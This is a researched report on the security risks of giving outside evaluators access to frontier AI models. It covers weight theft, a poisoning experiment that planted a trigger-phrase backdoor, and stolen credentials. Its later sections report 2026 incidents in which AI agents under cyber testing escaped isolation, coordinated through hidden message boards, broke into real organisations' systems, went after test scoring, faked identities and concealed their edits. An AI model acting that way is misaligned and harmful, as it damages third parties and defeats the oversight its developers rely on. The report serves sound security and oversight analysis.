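| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff computers |
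| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest security levels but much less about the top two, where some thought no system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states.

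SL2 does not cover insiders. An evaluator who holds the weights is effectively an insider, so a developer who hands them over needs at least SL3 at both its own premises and the evaluator's. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, in which case even a small evaluation team would noticeably increase the total. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

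Deep access matters most for weight theft. A customer would have to break into the developer's systems, but an evaluator with a local copy is already past most of the obstacles. At AL1 or AL2, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the evaluator's advantage over a customer is much smaller.

### What a rival could do with methods and data

A rival that steals a model's weights gets one finished model, but knowing how the company built it could also help the rival build its next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the theft of such knowledge, which includes techniques, methods and design choices that make a model better or cheaper. It reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company using methods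 two years out of date would need eight times as much computing power for the same result. Stealing the newer methods could remove that disadvantage, but the thief would still have to pay for the training.

Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Stealing weights means moving a terabyte of data over a network or on a disk, but an engineer can remember an idea and repeat it in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such knowledge can escape, including conference talks and visible screens. The people they consulted rated exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the least capable.

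Training data would give a rival some of the same help. The raw material is often public or for sale, so knowing how a company selected and cleaned it, and which examples it used to refine the model afterwards, may be more useful than the text itself. Customers see none of this, but an AL3 evaluator may see the training data and the company's complete test reports, and will still know what was in them after the contract ends. The loss of methods is therefore a real drawback of deep access, though the developer can limit it by deciding what each evaluator needs to read.

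### Changing the model itself

An outsider with permission to change a model could carry out what Hurel and colleagues call model manipulation. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. This may create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

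In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest poisoning experiment to that date. They wanted to know whether an attacker has to control a certain percentage of the training data, as earlier research had assumed, or just a certain number of documents. The difference matters because bigger models train on more text, so they should be harder to poison if the percentage is what counts.

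The researchers made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text and adding the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned from these documents would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using 20 tokens of training text per parameter and mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all, to allow for chance.

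They then tested the models on 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when the tokens are less probable. One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create a backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest models and by 400 or more in the others. A rise of 50 indicates clearly worse text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

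The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models in the main comparison and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked on both. Davies and Gal (2025) conclude in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers may need only a small, fixed number of documents.

This is strong evidence, but only about making a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure and not very dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or evading safeguards, which earlier work found harder to implant. An attacker's backdoor would also have to survive the further training a model gets before release.

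The experiment also did not depend on an evaluator's access. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text online that a model may later learn from. Anthropic argues that the attacker's main difficulty has always been getting chosen material into the training set, not producing enough of it. An evaluator could find this easier. Someone who knows what is in the training data, as an AL3 evaluator may, could better judge which sources to target. Someone with permission to fine-tune can supply training examples directly, and the researchers found similar weaknesses in fine-tuning.

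Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy that the developer later deletes has little opportunity to sabotage the product. Write access to the version awaiting release would be much more dangerous, particularly after final testing.

The three kinds of interference differ mainly in where the attacker's work is stored:

| | What the attacker supplies | What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts |
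|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Their own prompts | Nothing in the model | The attacker's own session | Until the session ends |
| Prompt injection | Text hidden in material the model will read | Nothing in the model | People whose model reads that text | As long as the text stays in place and still works |
| Manipulation | Training examples, or direct changes to the weights | The model's weights | Potentially every user of that version | Until the developer repairs or replaces it |

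Manipulating a model's weights has a more lasting effect than a jailbreak, because the altered weights are loaded for every conversation, while a jailbreak exists only in the text of one conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. A backdoor is also hard to find by ordinary testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by accident.

### From a stolen login to deeper access

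Hurel and colleagues describe how accidental exposure, stolen credentials and accounts left open can let a fairly unsophisticated attacker start with black-box access and work towards the model's internals, which security specialists call privilege escalation. RAND likewise notes that "third-party auditors could have privileged access to internal networks", from which an intruder could launch the next stage of an attack.

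Suppose an evaluation company has API access to an unreleased model, and an attacker tricks one of its employees into entering a password on a fake login page. At first the attacker can only send prompts. But the employee's files may contain test results that describe the model's weaknesses, along with tokens for the test environment. One of those tokens might allow more than the tests required, such as fine-tuning the model. The attacker could also write to the developer from the employee's real email account and ask for wider access, or send an infected file to a contact there. If that gets them into the developer's network, they can start looking for the weights. Each step is harder to notice than an attack from an unknown address because it uses trust that somebody has already granted.

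The sequence is hypothetical, but companies have suffered similar attacks for years. In the 2013 breach of Target, an American retailer, attackers hacked a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to reach parts of Target's network that held customers' data. Stealing a login can be inexpensive. RAND cites a service that could get past some forms of multifactor authentication for $400 a month. RAND also cites Google Cloud figures in which weak passwords accounted for nearly half of the security incidents on customers' accounts.

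Stolen credentials can also make the shallow attacks more productive. Developers limit how many queries an account can send, which slows distillation, the training of a copy on a model's answers. RAND notes that an attacker with a developer employee's login might be able to reset the query counter on a customer account. The attacker would then get enough answers for distillation without access to the weights.

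An account that stays open after a project ends gives an attacker more time and probably less scrutiny, because the evaluator's staff have moved on and nobody is likely to notice an unfamiliar login or a batch of queries at night. If the developer switched off the filters for a three-week test and never restored them for that account, anyone who later finds the password can use the unfiltered model. If the developer puts a newer version behind the same connection, the old account might even give access to a model that the evaluator had no permission to test.

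An attacker who steals an evaluator's password may gain access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off and a trusted connection to the developer, whereas a stolen customer account normally gives access only to the product on sale. How much further the attacker can go depends on the account's permissions when it was stolen, which can be broader than the evaluation ever required.

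## Has outside access led to leaks or theft?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a closed frontier model's weights through an outside evaluator. Other kinds of outside access have led to breaches. A model that Meta had sent to approved researchers leaked, and a group of hobbyists reportedly used a contractor's login to access an unreleased Anthropic model. In most of the remaining cases, the weak point was a customer, an employee or a supplier.

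### Approved researchers

In February 2023, Meta distributed its new language model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers. The complete model, including the weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, so Meta had no practical way to get the model back.

That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. Hurel and colleagues quote the letter's criticism that Meta had released LLaMA without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model." The largest version would have been easy to copy because its 65 billion numbers, at two bytes each, take up about 130 gigabytes. That fits on a laptop and takes less than 20 minutes to send at a gigabit per second.

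The RUSI paper classifies the leak as accidental exposure and attributes it to human and technical errors made worse by weak protection. That describes Meta's part, since the company did not mean to publish the model. But someone put the files on BitTorrent, and the paper does not identify that person. If that person did so knowingly, the case also looks a lot like what the paper calls model theft.

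The leak is good evidence about the danger of giving weights to many outsiders, but much weaker evidence about evaluators who work through an API, because they have no weights to upload.

### Contractors

Developers also hire outside companies to help train and check their models. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that one of Anthropic's contractors had left a folder open to anyone online, containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. (RUSI's text dates the report to July 2024, but its footnote gives the correct date, 23 July 2025.) Business Insider found no evidence of malicious use. A list of websites is much less sensitive than a model, but someone planning to poison the training data could use it to decide where to plant text.

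Hurel and colleagues use this folder as their example of access persistence, but the contractor had set the folder's permissions wrongly, not left access open after a project ended. Nobody appears to have exploited the mistake. Their report therefore has no real case of access persistence, although they call ending access on time a core precaution.

The more serious contractor case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for general release. It offered a preview to large companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to about 40 other organisations to help them find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got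 into Mythos on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

According to passages of Bloomberg's article quoted on Slashdot, a technology news forum, the group looked for information about unreleased models, partly by running bots that searched unsecured websites. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train models, had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of other models, and the group used it to guess where Mythos was.

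The worker already had a valid login and used it for something Anthropic had not authorised, so nobody had to trick the worker into giving up a password, as happens in the phishing attacks that security specialists usually worry about. The login also seems to have worked for more models than the job required, since Bloomberg's source said that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models too.

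The evidence that the group gained access is fairly good. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. It does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

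The group apparently did little harm. Its members reportedly avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice them. They had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could have ended their use by closing the connection. The headline of the Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is misleading, because the group used the model but did not leak it.

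It is less clear whether this counts as a breach through an evaluator. SiliconANGLE describes the worker's employer as a contractor "that evaluates Anthropic models". According to Slashdot's extract, the worker got the permissions from a company they had done "contract work evaluating Anthropic's AI models" for, and Bloomberg withheld that company's name. "Evaluating" could mean independent safety testing, but AI companies also pay people to rate a model's answers for use in further training. If the company did safety testing, this is the first known breach of a closed frontier model through an outside evaluator. If it supplied raters, the case is more relevant to how Anthropic managed its contractors than to outside testing. Either way, it is the closest known case to the one RUSI warned about. It became public three weeks before RUSI's report, which does not mention it.

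### Customers, employees and suppliers

DeepSeek allegedly distilled OpenAI's models through customer access. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI alleged abuse of its API but no illegal or improper access, and the US government said it was looking into distillation by Chinese companies. Even if the allegation is correct, tighter rules for evaluators would not have prevented the distillation.

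Distillation may since have become cheaper. In October 2026, the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that the flaw let researchers move a model's reasoning traces to another model. A rival could have trained a model on those traces. Despite the article's title, researchers demonstrated the flaw and no theft was reported.

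Employees are a better-documented source of leaks. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice charged a former Google engineer with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he took information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Hurel and colleagues found too little public detail to tell whether anyone had used it to reproduce a model. Engineers can get such material through their jobs, and few outside evaluators would need it.

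The theft of tokens from Salesloft, which Google reported in August 2025, is more relevant to evaluators, although no frontier model was at risk. Salesloft's Drift chatbot connected to clients' Salesforce accounts with tokens, which let one program act inside another without a password. The attackers used the stolen tokens to copy large amounts of client data, then searched it for passwords and access keys, presumably to break into more systems. An evaluator that keeps tokens for several developers would be a similarly attractive target, because one break-in could give access to all of them.

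Developers have also had material exposed in incidents that did not involve an outsider's login. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of unreleased models, lists a reported hack of OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and two mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026. One revealed information about Mythos before its announcement, and the other exposed source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

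In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached Slack messages, meeting notes and pay details. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, customers' conversations or model weights, and that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. A developer worried about giving evaluators access should compare that risk with its existing security weaknesses.

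### How many of RUSI's examples involve an evaluator?

Hurel and colleagues give one main real-world example for each of their eight risk categories. None involves an evaluator of a closed frontier model:

| Risk category | Example | Whose access the case involved |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI models | Customer |
| Capability reconstruction | Trade-secret charges against a former Google engineer | Employee |
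| Model manipulation | WormGPT, a tool for criminals | None needed: its creator fine-tuned an openly available model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot | None needed: an attacker could send an email |
| Credential compromise | Theft of Salesloft's Drift tokens | Software supplier |
| Accidental exposure | The LLaMA leak | Approved researchers |
| Access persistence | The open folder of fine-tuning guidance | Contractor |
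| Weaponisation | A cybercriminal's use of Claude Code | Customer |

LLaMA is the closest example of outside access leading to a leak. Meta gave the model to outside researchers, and Hurel and colleagues write that this was for safety and security work. However, LLaMA was not a closed model in the report's sense, because the researchers had the files. WormGPT is less relevant, since its creator started from GPT-J 6B, a model anyone can download.

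On capability reconstruction, the authors also cite two experiments by Carlini and various colleagues. One recovered training data from GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had already released. The other extracted the last layer of closed commercial models, but through the public API that any customer could use. Both are examples of research finding a weakness rather than causing a leak.

The authors warn that their examples are "not necessarily specific to third-party evaluations". This understates the problem, since none of the eight involved one. The examples still show that the general types of attack are real, and some carry over well to evaluations. Stolen tokens, for instance, work the same way whether the supplier runs a chatbot or a safety test. But the examples don't show how often evaluators cause leaks, or whether evaluators are more dangerous than the customers and employees in the table.

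### Are leaks rare, or do they go unreported?

One explanation for the lack of known cases is that evaluators seldom leak anything. There are few of them, the developer knows who they are, and most never hold the weights. David Lindner, a security executive at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the companies in its limited release, which made unauthorised use almost inevitable. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one failure is about 86%. With an evaluation team of ten, it is about 1%. (Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but the article gives no evidence for this beyond the forum group's success.)

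The record is too short to show that the risk is very low. The British and US government institutes had together reported about 70 evaluations by May 2026. Assuming that none led to a leak and that each carried the same independent risk, a leak rate of about 4% per evaluation would still produce no leaks one time in 20. If only one leak in five became public, a rate of about 21% would be equally consistent with no reported leaks. These rates are upper limits, not estimates, and private evaluators may be more or less careful than government ones.

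There is even less evidence about the theft of weights. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted full white-box access to a closed model, so the lack of thefts through such access is not evidence that it is safe.

The other explanation is that leaks happen and the public does not hear about them. The LLaMA leak became known because somebody offered the model to everyone. A government or company that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The Mythos group also tried to avoid attention, and its activity became public because someone spoke to a journalist. Anthropic has not said whether it had noticed the group by then. Futurism suggested that less scrupulous people may have used Mythos without Anthropic knowing, which is speculation but hard to rule out.

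There is firmer evidence that an incident at an evaluator can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. OpenAI had disclosed a breakout by its own models nine days earlier. According to a letter from 22 members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the earliest of the Anthropic incidents occurred in April and the evaluator was Irregular. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revealed a fourth case in September. These incidents were caused by models rather than thieves, but if nobody noticed a model attacking real companies for about three months, a person copying test results could probably escape notice too.

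The members of Congress asked Anthropic why Irregular had not detected the incidents. They also asked how often in the past year internally deployed models had exceeded their authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. Their need to ask suggests that outsiders can learn little about such events unless a company volunteers the information.

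Hurel and colleagues noted the lack of a comprehensive reporting system, but some public records exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor, which lists the Mythos case as *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), with an AI-generated summary. That entry followed press coverage, and a monitor that depends on the press cannot list a leak that a developer and an evaluator settle privately. A legal duty to inform a regulator might not fill this gap unless the regulator published what it learned.

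Both explanations are probably partly right. Theft of weights through evaluators is probably rare, because hardly any evaluators have had access to them. Unauthorised use of unreleased models is easier than theft and harder to notice, so the single reported case is more likely to be an undercount.

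## What happened when the models being tested attacked outside systems?

In the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' computers, or tried to, during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had told the models to attack anything outside the tests. The largest break-in, at Hugging Face, began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so it is weak evidence about outside evaluators. The other incidents happened during outside evaluations by the private company Irregular and Britain's AISI.

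### OpenAI's own test and the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software packages only through an internal service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online.

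OpenAI had missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training runs had been leaving one another messages on the package service since May, and some had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it crashed. OpenAI then fixed the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board that used a completely different mechanism, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders had not understood how significant the messages were.

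METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the benchmark unintentionally included some flaws that nobody could exploit. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had got those answers. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test solutions, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI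 had never built the check they expected, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On four other services, they used four accounts whose owners had left their credentials exposed online. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

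Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that worked with METR on the investigation, attributes about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. An outside evaluator that tests only models awaiting release might never have seen the prototype.

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. METR accepted no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

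OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. The investigation did not cover the events of May or how OpenAI handled the alerts, so OpenAI is the main source on its own failures there.

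### The intrusions at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cyber tests on 23 July. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three intrusions across six runs. In all of them, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in, or alongside, a test environment run by Irregular. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. Neither company knew that the machines were actually online.

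Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day the review began. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations, though three days later it was still trying to reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth intrusion, from January. The July review had missed it because the AI agent that did the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

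| Model | What it did | Known effect | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has given few details | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | The model took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
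| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's database | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model gained access to the company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

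Anthropic changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Claude had been told that it was offline, and it repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributed the intrusions to biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

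The best evidence for the new view comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers restarted the model partway through the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, weaker evidence should have had more effect on its behavior.

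The internal research model looked worse in similar experiments than it had in July. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

Anthropic also built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30% figure doesn't show how often they would attack a real company.

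### Three more developers with the same problem

OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that its case at Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Irregular had reported the case to OpenAI on 29 July. The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise and had been told they were offline. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. The case closely resembles the one involving Opus 4.7, and the two companies may have used the same exercise, but neither has named the target.

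Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. According to The News, a Pakistani newspaper, Meta's model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had changed the other company's internal systems.

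Google was the last of the four developers to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 September that Irregular had informed all four in late July. Anthropic gives a slightly different account, saying it found its own cases and notified Irregular.

Irregular stressed that the fault was simple, saying that the models had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that there were "no current open issues". *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August a spokesperson called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not say whether other clients had experienced it. If Constantin's dates are right, Irregular had already told Google by then. Client confidentiality could explain the silence, but the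 silence left the public with an incomplete count for another six weeks.

EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day. The quick repair makes the delay in finding the fault look worse. The earliest known intrusion from an Irregular environment took place in January, about six months before anyone noticed the open connection.

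### The test at AISI

AISI's test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes both choices as common practice in frontier AI testing.

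In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that AISI had not sanctioned:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The count of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably not just luck. If both were equally likely to misbehave, chance would produce a result this favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were not entirely so, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent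 had left in public.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteers and created fake identities to press one volunteer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in the four intrusions at Irregular.

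AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The activity had by then gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. AISI found no resulting harm. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in a secure environment. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful, not because a technical barrier prevented it.

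AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it did not explain how they could use the internet.

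AISI had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its work.

Later that month, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of AISI's experiments with simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The pattern was strongest in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

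### Was it poor security or the models' behaviour?

The three settings involved different failures. OpenAI had put up a barrier, and the models broke through it. At Irregular, the developers thought a barrier was in place, but nobody had switched it on. AISI had chosen not to block internet access and relied on the agents to use it only as intended.

Some outside experts blame the Irregular cases on carelessness. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that keeping a model offline during a test is a matter of "basic control measures". The facts largely support this. The models at Irregular did not have to defeat any isolation to break into outside systems, and Anthropic believes the intrusions would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as planned.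 Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan tests AI models before release, suggested to Semafor that existing best practices may no longer be enough. His point applies better to OpenAI, whose models defeated a control that earlier models presumably could not get past.

Open internet access made the attacks possible, but whether one happened also depended on the model. All seven models at AISI had open access, and five of them took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. If they had misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, about nine of those runs would have included such an action. Some of the five may have been less capable rather than better behaved, and AISI's incident report does not settle this.

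Another thing the settings had in common was that many of the agents could not finish their task in the intended way. OpenAI's benchmark contained impossible tasks, some of AISI's prompts made the challenge look impossible, and in at least two of the Irregular cases Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Evaluators can make such attacks less likely by checking that each task has a solution, although AISI's experience shows that this would not prevent them all.

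There is little reason to doubt that the attacks took place, although the companies may have described them with customers in mind. A story about a model that hacks real businesses advertises how capable it is, and OpenAI's announcement encouraged security teams to apply for access to its cyber models. But Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI had connected it with its own models, and AISI has no model to sell. The intrusions at Irregular also relied mostly on simple weaknesses such as poor passwords, which would make a weak advertisement.

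Another case followed in October, when agents in an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They did not get any private data. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked outside systems. That scan could have missed a case, as Anthropic's first scan did.

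### How the incidents compare with RUSI's warning

Hurel and colleagues published their report for RUSI two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The Irregular cases closely fit their warning about private agreements and unsettled terms. Anthropic told its model that it was offline because the company believed Irregular's environment was offline. Anthropic described the error as a misunderstanding between the two companies. If a shared checklist had made one of them responsible for testing the connection, they might have found the fault in January.

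RUSI did not foresee what the accident would lead to, since it rated only dangers that come from people. The failures at Irregular and AISI belong in the matrix's row for environment and scaffolding, where RUSI marked weaponisation as not applicable. A developer who used the matrix to assess Irregular's tests would have found no warning that the model might attack an outside system.

The scope of RUSI's warning included Irregular but not the other two settings, a government tester and a developer's own tests. Leaving out internal tests matters when comparing risks, because OpenAI's agents did more documented damage than those in any of the outside evaluations. No outsider controlled the environment OpenAI's agents ran in, so keeping outside evaluators out would not have protected Hugging Face.

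RUSI can't fairly be blamed for missing events that nobody had discovered. The January intrusion took place while RUSI's reviewers were reading the draft, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Irregular had a representative on RUSI's taskforce, but Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the open connection until July.

In 2026, the evaluator METR also faced the kind of attack that RUSI did emphasise, with much milder results. In March, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case. The stolen key worked only for publicly available models. The March theft is a real case of credential compromise at an evaluator, which RUSI's own examples did not include.

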